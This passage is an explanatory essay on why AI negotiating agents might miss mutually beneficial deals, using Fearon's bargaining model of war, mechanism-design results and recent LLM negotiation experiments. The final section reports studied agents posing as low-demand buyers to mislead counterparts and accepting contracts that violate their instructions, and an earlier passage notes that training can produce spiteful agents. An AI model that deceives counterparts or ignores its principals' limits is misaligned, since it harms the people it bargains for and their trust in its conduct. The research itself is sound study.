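# Why AI agents might fail to reach deals that both sides prefer

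## The puzzle of a costly breakdown

Bargaining failure occurs when two parties both end up worse off than they would have been under a deal available to them. For example, a company and a union might lose a month of output and wages to a strike, then sign roughly the contract that was on offer at the start. Economists and political scientists have long studied such failures among people, firms and governments. Researchers now also study them among AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal with some independence, because people have begun to let these agents bargain for them.

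Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is an early example. For one week, the AI company ran a classified-ads market for 69 of its employees, in which each employee, or principal, had a Claude agent to buy and sell for them. No human stepped in once trading had begun. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In one, the seller's agent asked for about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65.

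Suppose the seller would accept any price above $40 for the bicycle, and it is worth $90 to the buyer. Any price in between leaves both people better off than no sale, and the sale gives them $50 of value to share. If one agent refused to go below $75 and the other refused to go above $55, there would be no sale and that $50 would be lost. The $40 is the seller's reservation value, the least it will accept in a deal. The buyer's reservation value is the most it will pay, here $90. A party's reservation value equals what it expects from breakdown, the costly outcome when the two sides make no deal or fail to keep one.

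A lost bicycle sale matters little, but companies already let agents negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to dramatically cut the costs of doing business in digital markets. If agents make searching and haggling easier, people should miss fewer deals. If capable agents still miss them, something other than the effort of negotiating must be the cause.

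### Why not settle first?

The standard treatment of the problem comes from the study of war. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the observation that wars are costly but keep happening. James Fearon, a political scientist then at the University of Chicago, noted that scholars explain this in three ways: leaders may be irrational, they may enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, or they may weigh the costs properly and fight anyway. He wanted to know what conditions the third explanation requires, so he treated each state as a single rational actor.

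Fearon argued that after a war, both sides would have been better off with the same final settlement without the deaths and debts. He disagreed with many scholars, who thought most wars were easy to explain because both governments preferred the gamble of fighting to any settlement available to them both. Economists call the inefficiency Fearon described *ex post*, or after the event. An outcome is inefficient if all the agents involved prefer some other available outcome, so any war in which both sides suffer losses is inefficient, even if the victor considers it a success. Governments know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, which gives them every reason to look for a settlement *ex ante*, or before the event. The puzzle is what stops them from reaching one.

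### The bargaining range

Fearon used a small model to show that such settlements exist. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1, which might be a territory or a sum of money. If they settle, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, both positive and in the same units as the prize.

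Comparing a certain share with a gamble requires the idea of expected utility: multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up. For A the fight is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA. For B it is worth 1 − p − cB. These are the two reservation values. Suppose for now that both sides are risk-neutral, so that a sure $50 is exactly as good to them as a coin toss for $100. A then prefers a deal to the fight when x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which rearranges to x less than p + cB. Both prefer the deal whenever

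p − cA < x < p + cB.

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to breakdown. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of fighting. The odds of winning affect only where the range lies, so being stronger gets a side better terms but gives it no reason to fight. With costs of 0.1 on each side, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9 if A has an 80% chance of winning, and from 0.2 to 0.4 if A has a 30% chance.

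In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Or they can each pay $20 to fight, with even odds of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so neither should accept less than $30. Yet any split that gives each player more than $30 makes both better off than fighting. Each player's share can therefore be anywhere between $30 and $70, and the width of that range, $40, is the sum of the two players' costs of fighting.

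The model shows that good deals exist but does not single one out. Both players want to avoid wasting $40, but they have opposite interests over every dollar between $30 and $70.

Sensible choices don't guarantee a good deal either. Suppose both players name their demands at the same time. If the demands total $100 or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise they fight, and each expects to end up with $30. If both ask for $50, neither can gain by changing its demand alone, since asking for more would cause a fight and asking for less would give money away. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. But it is also an equilibrium for both to demand $75. Either player could avoid the fight only by lowering its demand to $25, which is less than the $30 it expects from fighting. So they fight and average $30 each, when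 they could have had $50 each.

### What the result assumes

Fearon needed three assumptions and thought none of them particularly strong.

One assumption is that there is a single true probability of A winning, and that both sides know it exists even if they do not know the number. If each player in the $100 game is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no split gives both of them that much. But they cannot both be right, so rational opponents should realise that a bargaining range exists even when their own estimates imply that there is none. Fearon attributed these conflicting estimates to private information, which is something one side knows about its strength, costs or values that the other does not.

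The argument also requires that neither side like taking risks. Risk aversion doesn't weaken it. If a risk-averse party values the whole prize at 1 and getting nothing at 0, it values a sure share x at x or more. The fight is still worth p − cA to A, so A accepts every deal that it would accept if it were risk-neutral, and possibly others. For example, suppose two players can split $100 or toss a coin for it, and each would rather have a sure $45 than the toss. Both then prefer any split that gives each of them between $45 and $55, even though the toss costs nothing. Fearon compared a leader who likes such gambles to a compulsive gambler, willing to keep betting until the state and the regime are gone. He doubted that many leaders have been like that, but thought Hitler might have been.

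Finally, the prize must be divisible, so that the sides can choose any split between 0 and 1. If one side must get all of it, as with a throne, the few possible settlements may all fall outside the range. Fearon accepted this logic but doubted that it explains many wars, because the side that gets the prize can usually compensate the other in some other way.

### Two explanations that fall short

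A familiar explanation of war is that no one enforces agreements between states. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued that wars occur because nothing exists to prevent them. Fearon granted that the lack of a world government makes force possible, but this leaves open why anyone would use force when it is costly whoever wins. Nobody polices the players in the $100 game either, and they still do better by taking $50 each. To explain war by missing enforcement, one has to show that a particular deal would fail because one side would later gain by breaking it. This is a commitment problem, and it arises only in specific circumstances. Similarly, it may well be true that no court could hold two AI agents to their bargain, but that alone does not explain why they would end up in a costly breakdown.

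The other common explanation, that each side expects to gain by fighting, is incomplete because it leaves out the deals that both sides would accept instead. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita gave it a formal version, in which war can be rational if both sides expect more from it than from remaining at peace. In the $100 game, each player expects to gain $30 from the fight, which is better than walking away with nothing but worse than a $50 share. Under Fearon's assumptions, there is always at least one deal that both sides would prefer to fighting.

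### From states to bargaining agents

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies the framework to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Clifton still defines costly conflict as inefficiency after the event, but adds miscoordination to Fearon's causes, since agents may guess wrongly which of several acceptable deals the other will insist on. Clifton concedes that the definition does not single out especially bad conflicts. Under it, a lost bicycle sale and a ruinous war are the same kind of failure.

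A lawsuit is the closest civilian match to Fearon's model, and Fearon noted that research on pretrial bargaining parallels his analysis. Suppose agents for two companies are arguing over a $100,000 bill. The claimant has a 60% chance of winning in court, and each company would pay $15,000 in fees. The claimant expects to gain $45,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $75,000, so any settlement between those figures is better for both than going to court. Sabotage and wasteful races have much the same structure, since whatever the two sides spend on harming or outrunning each other reduces what they could have shared. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws on Fearon for high-stakes situations of this sort, in which extreme pressure to defect could make it hard for agents to establish trust. Delay also wastes value, even when nobody fights. If the prize loses $2 in value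 each day the agents haggle, settling on the tenth day wastes about $20.

In ordinary trade, breakdown means a lost sale, and each party's reservation value comes from its outside option, the best it can do without this deal. The seller may have another buyer, and the buyer may have another shop. Fearon can guarantee a bargaining range because a fight destroys part of a prize that the two sides could have divided, but a trade may have no such range. If the bicycle is worth $80 to its owner and only $60 to the buyer, no price suits both, and they lose only time by walking away.

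Agents must also bargain within limits set by their principals. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent under such mandates, which may include limits on discounts or a cap on spending. Mandates can block a deal that both principals would accept. The bicycle's owner might accept $40 and the buyer might pay $90, but if the seller's agent may not go below $70 and the buyer's agent may not go above $60, there will be no sale. Xie also shows that two agents can apply the same fairness rule and still fail to trade. Suppose both want to split the gain evenly on an item that cost the seller $40. The seller's agent estimates that the item is worth $100 to the buyer, so it asks for $70. The buyer's agent estimates the value at $60, so it offers $50.

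It also matters whose losses count. Fearon set aside cases where leaders start wars at other people's expense, but when an AI agent walks away from a deal, its principal normally bears the loss. Clifton therefore distinguishes conflict that AI systems themselves would count as a loss from conflict that humans would. Even when two agents reach a deal they both prefer, it can leave both principals with something that doesn't suit them. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees after a five-minute chat about what each person liked to read. An agent's ranking of the books matched its principal's on 61% of pairs, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals, rather than because of how they traded.

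### When no deal would suit both

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that situations with nothing to agree on are rare. Cooperation is impossible only under pure conflicting interest, where whatever helps one agent hurts the other. Two players with two choices each can face 144 distinct games, counting only differences in how they rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. Dividing $100 with no way to lose any of it is pure conflict. If the players could also end up in a fight that destroys $40, they have mixed motives, because both want to avoid the fight. AI researchers have nonetheless worked a lot on games such as chess and Go, in which there is no deal to make. The paper estimates that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with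 2% in economics.

An agent's preferences can also mean that no deal is better for both sides than fighting. Clifton describes a purely spiteful agent, which acts to minimise what the other side gets. In the $100 game, a fight leaves its opponent with $30 on average. The opponent would accept only deals that give it more than that, so the spiteful agent refuses them all. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred terms. If two such agents each insist on $60, they will fight. Neither case is inefficient in the sense defined above, because at least one agent prefers the conflict to every deal on offer. Clifton considers such extremes unlikely.

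Milder spite is easier to imagine, and it narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. If an agent subtracts s dollars from its own satisfaction for every dollar the other side receives, the fight is worth 30 − 30s to it, and a share of x dollars is worth x − s(100 − x). It prefers the deal only if x exceeds (30 + 70s)/(1 + s). Without spite, the threshold is $30, as before. At s = 0.5 it rises to about $43, and if both agents are this spiteful, the range shrinks from $30–$70 to roughly $43–$57. If both have s = 1, only the even split is left, and both are indifferent between it and fighting.

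An agent with s = 1 cares only about its lead over its opponent. Developers could produce this kind of spite by accident. Clifton points out that if they select the agents that perform best relative to their opponents, they reward agents that sacrifice some of their own return to harm their opponents.

A taste for risk works in a similar way. If an agent values a share x of the prize at x squared, half the prize is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. With even odds and a cost of 0.2 on the same scale, a fight is still worth 0.3 to this agent, but it now needs about $55 of the $100 before it prefers a deal. If its opponent is risk-neutral, both prefer a deal that gives the agent between about $55 and $70. If both agents have this taste for risk, no split satisfies both, because each needs about $55.

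Even when some range of mutually acceptable deals remains, a narrow range is easier to miss. A player who aims for the even split can misjudge it by almost $20 and still land inside a range of $30 to $70, but can misjudge it by less than $7 if the range is $43 to $57.

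## Private information and the incentive to misstate it

An agent can miss the bargaining range because it does not know where the range ends. To settle a dispute, A has to leave B at least as much as B expects from a fight, and A often does not know how much that is. Historians explain many wars as the result of one government's wrong guess about how far it could push another. Fearon thought this explanation was incomplete. If both sides lose by a wrong guess, both would gain by telling each other what they know, so a full explanation has to include what stops them. In July 1914, for example, German leaders could have asked Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Truthful answers, if Germany had believed them, might have prevented the First World War.

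Fearon argues that each side wants to avoid the fight but also wants good terms, and that wanting good terms gives it a reason to mislead. A side that seems stronger or more willing to fight than it is can get a larger share. Sometimes a side instead hides its strength, because an opponent who knew about it could prepare.

### A gamble on the other side's costs

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each has an even chance of winning a fight. A fight costs A 0.1. It costs B either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

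A fight is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A. It is worth 0.4 to a low-cost B and 0.2 to a high-cost B. A low-cost B will therefore accept any demand up to 0.6, which leaves it 0.4, and a high-cost B will accept any demand up to 0.8. A can ask for 0.6 and be sure of getting it. Or it can ask for 0.8, which only the high-cost B accepts. If h is the probability that B has high costs, the larger demand gives A an average of

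0.8h + 0.4(1 − h) = 0.4 + 0.4h,

which is more than 0.6 whenever h is above one half. At h = 70%, A expects 0.68 from the larger demand, so it gains by asking for 0.8, and a fight follows 30% of the time.

This is the risk-return trade-off. A larger demand brings A more if B accepts it, but B is less likely to accept. A's choice is rational but wasteful. Each fight with a low-cost B destroys 0.2, which averages 0.06 across all disputes. If A knew B's costs, it would demand exactly as much as each type would give, never fight, and get 0.74 on average. A therefore bears the whole expected loss of 0.06, and would give up as much as that to learn B's costs.

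The more a fight would cost A, the more careful A becomes. If A's cost were 0.3, the probability that B is the high-cost type would have to exceed two thirds for the gamble to be worthwhile. But caution rarely removes the risk entirely. Suppose B's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.4, with every value equally likely, and A's cost is again 0.1. A's best demand is then 0.65, and B fights 37.5% of the time. To avoid any risk of a fight, A would have to demand only 0.5. Fearon proved that for a broad range of such distributions, A runs some risk of war if its own costs are low enough.

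### Why B's word is not enough

If B can tell A what a fight would cost it, a high-cost B has a reason to understate the figure, because it gets 0.4 if A asks for 0.6 but only 0.2 if A asks for 0.8. If A lowered its demand for anyone who claimed to have low costs, every B would make that claim, and A would learn nothing from it. Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing to make and nobody can check them. Fearon proved that in this kind of game, as long as A does not pick its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, so the announcement does not change the risk of a fight.

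In July 1914, Germany dismissed a Russian warning that turned out to be true. Russia's foreign minister told Germany's ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not stand for military measures against Serbia. The warning hardly changed anyone's mind in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted to hide how firmly Germany backed Austria because he feared it would make Germany look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do.

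Cheap talk can sometimes help. Fearon pointed to work by the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which a trader can credibly show that it is willing to negotiate seriously. Parties who meet often enough in similar disputes can also build a reputation. If B could prove its costs to A, which is called verifiable disclosure, A would not have to take B's word for them.

### Costly signals

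B's signal can inform A if it carries a burden or risk that a weaker or less determined B would not want to take on. States send such signals by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances or stationing soldiers abroad. Leaders also make public threats that would embarrass them at home if they backed down.

Suppose A can no longer dictate terms, and the two sides split the bargaining range evenly based on what A believes about B's costs. A gets 0.5 if it thinks B has low costs and 0.6 if it thinks B has high costs. Without any signal, A assumes B has high costs, since that is more likely, and asks for 0.6. Both types of B accept this, so there is no fight.

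A low-cost B wants to be recognised because its share would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. Throwing away a fixed sum of money would not help, because a high-cost B would also gain 0.1 from being believed and so would pay just as much. But B could signal its type by mobilising its troops if doing so had a 40% chance of setting off a fight. A low-cost B that mobilised would expect 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.46, which is more than the 0.4 it gets by staying quiet. A high-cost B would expect 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38, which is less than 0.4. Only the low-cost B would mobilise, so A could believe the signal.

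As a result, if 30% of opponents would lose little by fighting, a dispute that would have ended peacefully now ends in a fight 12% of the time. The actions that best distinguish determined opponents from bluffers are often the ones that could start a war, so Fearon concludes that costly signals do not generally remove the risk of war and may even increase it.

A small group might fight a much larger opponent, even in a war it is going to lose, to show that it is hard to subdue. Fearon mentioned Finland and the Chechens as possible examples. In ordinary bargaining, delay can also be a signal. In the model of *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, traders who expect large gains are more impatient and settle sooner than traders who expect small ones. A trader can therefore show that it has little to gain by holding out, but everyone who holds out loses time. The waste grows as the traders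 become less certain of each other's preferences.

### Russia and Japan in 1904

The Russo-Japanese War shows why a side may be unable to reveal its strength even when it wants to. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 90%, the two estimates add up to 140%. No split of the prize could then satisfy both sides unless the war's total cost was at least 40% of the prize's value.

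Fearon traced much of this disagreement to things that only Japan knew. Its intelligence service clearly understood Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew far better than the Russians how much a decade of reform and training had improved the Japanese army. Japan repeatedly offered compromises in 1903. The Tsar did not want a war in Asia, but he gave up almost nothing, because he and his advisers assumed that Japan was weaker and would have to settle for less.

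Most historians of the Russo-Japanese War think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had. Japan could not just announce that its army was good, because Russia had no reason to believe it. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but this would have made winning less likely. Evidence that Russia could check would have overcome its disbelief, but Russia could also have used that evidence to prepare.

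### The limits of any bargaining procedure

The bargaining procedure in these disputes is crude, and a better one might waste less. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, worked out what the best possible procedure could achieve between a seller with one object and a buyer who may want it.

Their theorem assumes that each trader knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval. The intervals overlap, so the object may be worth more to the seller than to the buyer. Both traders are risk-neutral. Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, unless an outsider puts in money or one of the traders would do better by staying away.

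The proof uses the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure. For any equilibrium of any haggling game, a trusted intermediary could ask both traders for their values, work out what each would have done in the game, and carry out the result. If a trader could gain by lying to the intermediary, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which both traders do best by reporting honestly.

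Getting both sides to report their values honestly and make every worthwhile trade can require a subsidy. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. An intermediary could charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither could improve its own price by lying. But if a bicycle is worth $40 to the seller and $90 to the buyer, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $90. The intermediary loses $50 because each trader collects the full $50 gain from the trade. The subsidy averages about $17 per pair of traders, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller average subsidy would make every worthwhile trade happen.

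Without a subsidy, some trades that would benefit both sides must fail. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied what is now called the sealed-bid double auction. The buyer and seller each write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise, the seller keeps the object. When values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which a seller with value s asks for ⅔s + ¼ and a buyer with value b offers ⅔b + 1/12. In this equilibrium, they trade only if b exceeds s by at least ¼, so they miss beneficial trades where the difference is smaller.

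A seller who values the bicycle at $40 asks for $51.67. A buyer who values it at $90 offers $68.33, and they trade at $60. A buyer who values it at $60 offers only $48.33, so there is no sale and they lose a possible joint gain of $20. The sale fails because the seller asked for more than the bicycle was worth to them and the buyer offered less, each trying to get a better deal.

The buyer's value is higher in half of all possible pairs, but it is higher by at least ¼ in only 9/32 of them. So 7/16 of worthwhile trades, or about 44%, never happen. These are the trades with the least to gain, so the average surplus falls by only about 16%, from 1/6 to 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, for these evenly spread values, no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining procedure yields a higher average surplus.

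Actual bargainers could do worse, because the same auction has many other equilibria, some much less efficient. But in the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, people captured a large part of the possible gains, and their bids roughly followed the equilibrium described above. Even if the bicycle can sell only at a fixed price of $50, when both traders agree to it, they get three quarters of the possible gains on average. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

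The theorem's result also does not hold when its conditions are not met. For example, if the seller never values the object above $50 and the buyer never values it below $60, a fixed price of $55 always works. The Ohio State University lecture notes *Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading," JET 1983* point out that the theorem also assumes traders cannot prove their values. The notes also show that the result depends on who owns the object at the start. If each trader owns half, and the one who reports the higher value buys the other out for a third of that value, the object always goes to the trader who values it more. Neither knows in advance whether it will buy or sell, so the incentives to exaggerate and understate its value cancel out.

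In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia found that two traders can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse. An earlier version of the paper also cites results in which the inefficiency disappears as the number of buyers and sellers becomes large. A market with many AI agents may therefore lose much less than two agents who can deal only with each other.

In the dispute over the prize of size 1, by contrast, both sides know that a deal exists. A rule that gave A 0.55 would prevent a fight, because both types of B would accept it. Bargaining breaks down because A can name its own terms and prefers to gamble.

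### Can both sides rationally expect to win?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. This idea, known as mutual optimism, is one of the most popular explanations of war. It is incomplete, because A and B in the risk-return example agree that the odds are even and still sometimes fight. It is also unclear how rational opponents could both be so confident.

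Fearon considered three ways in which this might happen. Leaders may be carried away by emotion, analysts may reach different conclusions because war is too complicated to predict, or the two sides may have private information. The first two involve agents who are not fully rational in the strict sense proposed by the game theorist John Harsanyi, for whom rational agents with the same information must give an event the same probability. Private information can lead rational agents to different estimates, but another game theorist, Robert Aumann, showed that there is a limit. If two rational agents start from the same beliefs, called a common prior, they cannot hold different estimates once the estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both of them, knows that the other knows, and so on. Russia could rationally be more confident than Japan thought justified. But if Russia had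 learned that a well-informed and rational Japan gave itself even odds, it should have considered that Japan might know something it didn't.

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) illustrates the point with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to a contest, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Suppose each plans to play only with a 4 or more, because a 4 beats three of the six numbers and loses to only two. Then if Bob agrees to play, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she should decline with a 4, and so should he. A willing opponent must then have at least a 5, so they should decline with a 5 for the same reason. That leaves only a 6 against a 6, where they would tie and both pay the fee, so they never play.

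They then proved a general version. Suppose that war needs the consent of both sides, that either side can choose a settlement instead, and that the terms do not depend on who chose it. Suppose also that the sides are rational, have a common prior and both know when war is about to begin. Then there is no equilibrium with war. The sides' chances of winning add up to 1, as do their shares in the settlement. Because war has costs, their expected payoffs from fighting add up to less than 1, so at least one side would do better by settling. The result holds even if the sides sometimes ignore bad news. It can fail if they start from different priors, which may be realistic for agents from different developers.

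In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar objected to the assumption that either side can impose peace. In one of their examples, war is worth ¼ to a country and the settlement gives it only ⅕. The country would rather fight, but its opponent can impose the settlement. War is impossible in this game even when both sides know everything, so the absence of war is not evidence about the role of optimism. Unlike someone who can turn down a bet and keep what they have, a threatened state cannot keep the peace just by declining to fight.

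Slantchev and Tarar preferred a model like the risk-return example. One side, S, makes an offer to D, which may be strong or weak. Suppose D wins 75% of the time if it is strong and 25% if it is weak, and war costs each side 0.1. S can offer 0.65, which satisfies either type, or 0.15, which satisfies only the weak one. The low offer is better for S unless S is more than about 71% sure that D is strong. War happens only if D is strong and S is "optimistic" enough to make the low offer. Slantchev and Tarar took this as proof that mutual optimism can cause war.

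Fey and Ramsay (2011) replied in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that this stretches the word "optimism", because S is optimistic that D will accept its offer, not that S would win a war. If S thinks there is a 70% chance that D is strong, it still makes the low offer, but it expects to win a war only 40% of the time. War is then worth 0.3 to S and 0.65 to a strong D. These add up to less than 1, so even by their own estimates there is a deal both would prefer, yet they fight. Fey and Ramsay compared mutual optimism to having two students in a shared office. If the light is sometimes on when only one student is in, having both there is not what turns it on.

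*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) shows that two countries can go to war even when each expects war to be worth less than a settlement, in cases where either side can attack alone. Suppose a third of countries have a hidden weakness, and a country without it beats one with it 65% of the time. All other matches are even. A country without the weakness expects to win 55% of its wars. If fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, war is worth 0.45 to that country, less than a settlement worth 0.5. But suppose it expects every other country without the weakness to attack. Its own decision then matters only if its opponent doesn't attack, and such an opponent must have the weakness. War against that opponent is worth 0.55, so it attacks too. There is also a peaceful equilibrium in which nobody attacks, so the outcome depends on what each side expects of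 the other.

The two camps also disagree about what happens after a refusal. When D rejects the low offer, S learns that D is strong, so S would like to make a better offer. Fey and Ramsay argued that if S and D had a hotline, S would call and there would be no war. Slantchev and Tarar replied that if S could always stop a war by calling again, S would never have to concede anything. They also showed that if D has three possible levels of strength, S may still be confident enough after one refusal to make another offer that is too low.

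Much of this dispute is about what to call the cause. Neither side denies that private information can lead to war, and Fey and Ramsay's theorem does not rule this out when one party can start a fight alone. For instance, a claimant can sue without the defendant's consent. Fearon doubted that rational disagreement about strength explains much in the case of real governments. If it did, leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances when an opponent refuses to back down, but he knew of no clear case in which they had. He did find that leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

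### Conflicts that outlast the uncertainty

If fighting shows each side what the other can do, their estimates should converge and they should settle. The political scientist Robert Powell saw this prediction as a weakness of informational explanations. His *War as a Commitment Problem* cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, which found that both sides usually understand each other's abilities, tactics and resolve after a few years. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten.

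Powell's other objection is that some wars begin because a side has learned enough about its opponent. In the usual models, a fully informed side always prefers to buy off its opponent, however much that takes, because it keeps what the fight would have destroyed. Britain's behavior in the 1930s didn't fit these models. It made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more certain of his aims and less willing to satisfy them. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler's demand for land in the east.

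Defenders of the informational view can answer part of this. Powell granted that uncertainty explains much about the years of concessions and may explain the early phase of many civil wars. Wars between states are also mostly short. The 78 fought from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only 13 lasted three years or more. Reputation could explain some of the longer conflicts, since a government may keep fighting a rebel group it understands well in order to discourage other rebels. Germany may also have misjudged Britain's resolve in 1939. Powell thought this fitted the first months of the war but not the summer of 1940, when Germany launched an all-out air offensive and planned an invasion.

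He concluded that such wars must have a cause that would operate even if both sides knew everything. He suggested a rapid shift in power, which can leave one side unable to promise credibly that it will keep to today's deal once it is stronger.

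## How language-model agents bargain with private information

Perfect bargainers sometimes fail to agree because each has a reason to hide what it knows. Language-model agents can also fail through simple mistakes, such as miscalculating what a contract is worth or overlooking a trade that both sides would like. A breakdown is strategic if perfect bargainers with the same aims and information would also fail to agree, and a failure of skill if they would not.

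Suppose a seller names a final price of $75 and loses a buyer who would have paid $70. If most buyers would pay $75, that price may have been the seller's best choice, and a more capable seller would have lost this sale too. If the buyer had already offered $70 and the seller misread the message, a more capable seller would have made the sale. Better models should therefore lose fewer deals through mistakes, but they won't necessarily lose fewer through strategy, and could lose more by exploiting private information more fully.

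The two kinds of failure can look identical in a transcript. To separate them, researchers need a game simple enough that they can calculate what perfect bargainers would lose in equilibrium. Any loss beyond that is a failure of skill. Agents can also lose less than perfect bargainers would, if they are more candid or concede sooner than is in their own interest.

### Measured against perfect bargainers

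*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) made this comparison with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In 9,840 negotiations, one agent played a supplier that makes a product for $30 a unit, and the other a shop that sells it for $60. They had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the shop knew whether demand was high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40; the supplier knew only that the two were equally likely. The agents exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

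An unsold unit and a missed sale each cost $30, so the best order equals the average demand. Allowing for variation in demand, the best order gives the two sides about $2,160 to share if demand is high and about $960 if it is low.

A high-demand buyer may gain by posing as a low-demand one, but only if it would otherwise get a small share of the surplus. Suppose the seller can take 87% of the surplus. An honest high-demand buyer then keeps about $280. If it takes the low-demand contract, it pays about $2,036 for 40 units, sells them all for $2,400 and keeps $364. If the two sides split the surplus evenly, the buyer keeps $1,080 by being honest and $720 by lying.

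Patience determines each agent's share. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, which is the fraction of its payoff it keeps after each extra round. With a factor of 0.9 for the seller and 0.4 for the buyer, delay reduces the buyer's payoff much more than the seller's, so perfect bargaining gives the buyer a share of only about 13%.

In each of the main experiment's 2,160 negotiations, a model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, and before counting delay they captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfect bargainers would need 1.25. The delay wasted 21% of the surplus when each round reduced both sides' payoffs by a tenth, and up to 34% when each round reduced the buyer's payoff by more than half.

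| | Reached a deal | Rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Perfect bargainers | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | None |

Across all nine models, the agents lost 33.8% of the surplus, including losses from delay, whereas perfect bargainers would have lost 3.6%. Only about a tenth of the agents' loss was therefore strategic. When the buyer made the first offer, perfect bargainers would have settled at once and lost nothing, but the agents still lost a third of the surplus.

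Much of the delay started with poor opening offers. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, which is halfway between the two levels of demand and suits neither. A seller playing optimally would open with a contract that a high-demand buyer accepts immediately, and a low-demand buyer would answer with a counteroffer that closes the deal in the second round. Liang and Xu classified 13.8% of high-demand buyers' moves as imitating a low-demand buyer, but these buyers imitated least when they were impatient, which is when the deception would have benefited them most.

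The loss from delay depends on the assumption that a deal is worth less with each round, which Liang and Xu treated as a stress test. A round between two agents takes seconds, so the assumption is more realistic when each round needs something slower, such as a manager's approval. When they removed the discount factors, the agents captured about as much surplus as before and took more rounds, 4.02 instead of 3.39.

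Some of the delay may also come from hard bargaining rather than a lack of skill. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 0.43 rounds longer than when the two swapped roles, and the seller earned $931 instead of $680. A seller can gain from holding out even though the delay reduces the total the two sides have to share.

Loss-making deals are clearer failures of skill. Liang and Xu had told every agent to refuse a contract that would lose it money. The weakest models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, and 36.2% of negotiations involving GPT-4o-mini ended in one. Buyers made most of these mistakes, agreeing to pay more than they could expect to earn from the goods. The two models that do not reason step by step before answering made nearly all of them. These deals also count as agreements, so a high agreement rate can include contracts that one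 side should have turned down.

### Agreements that waste value

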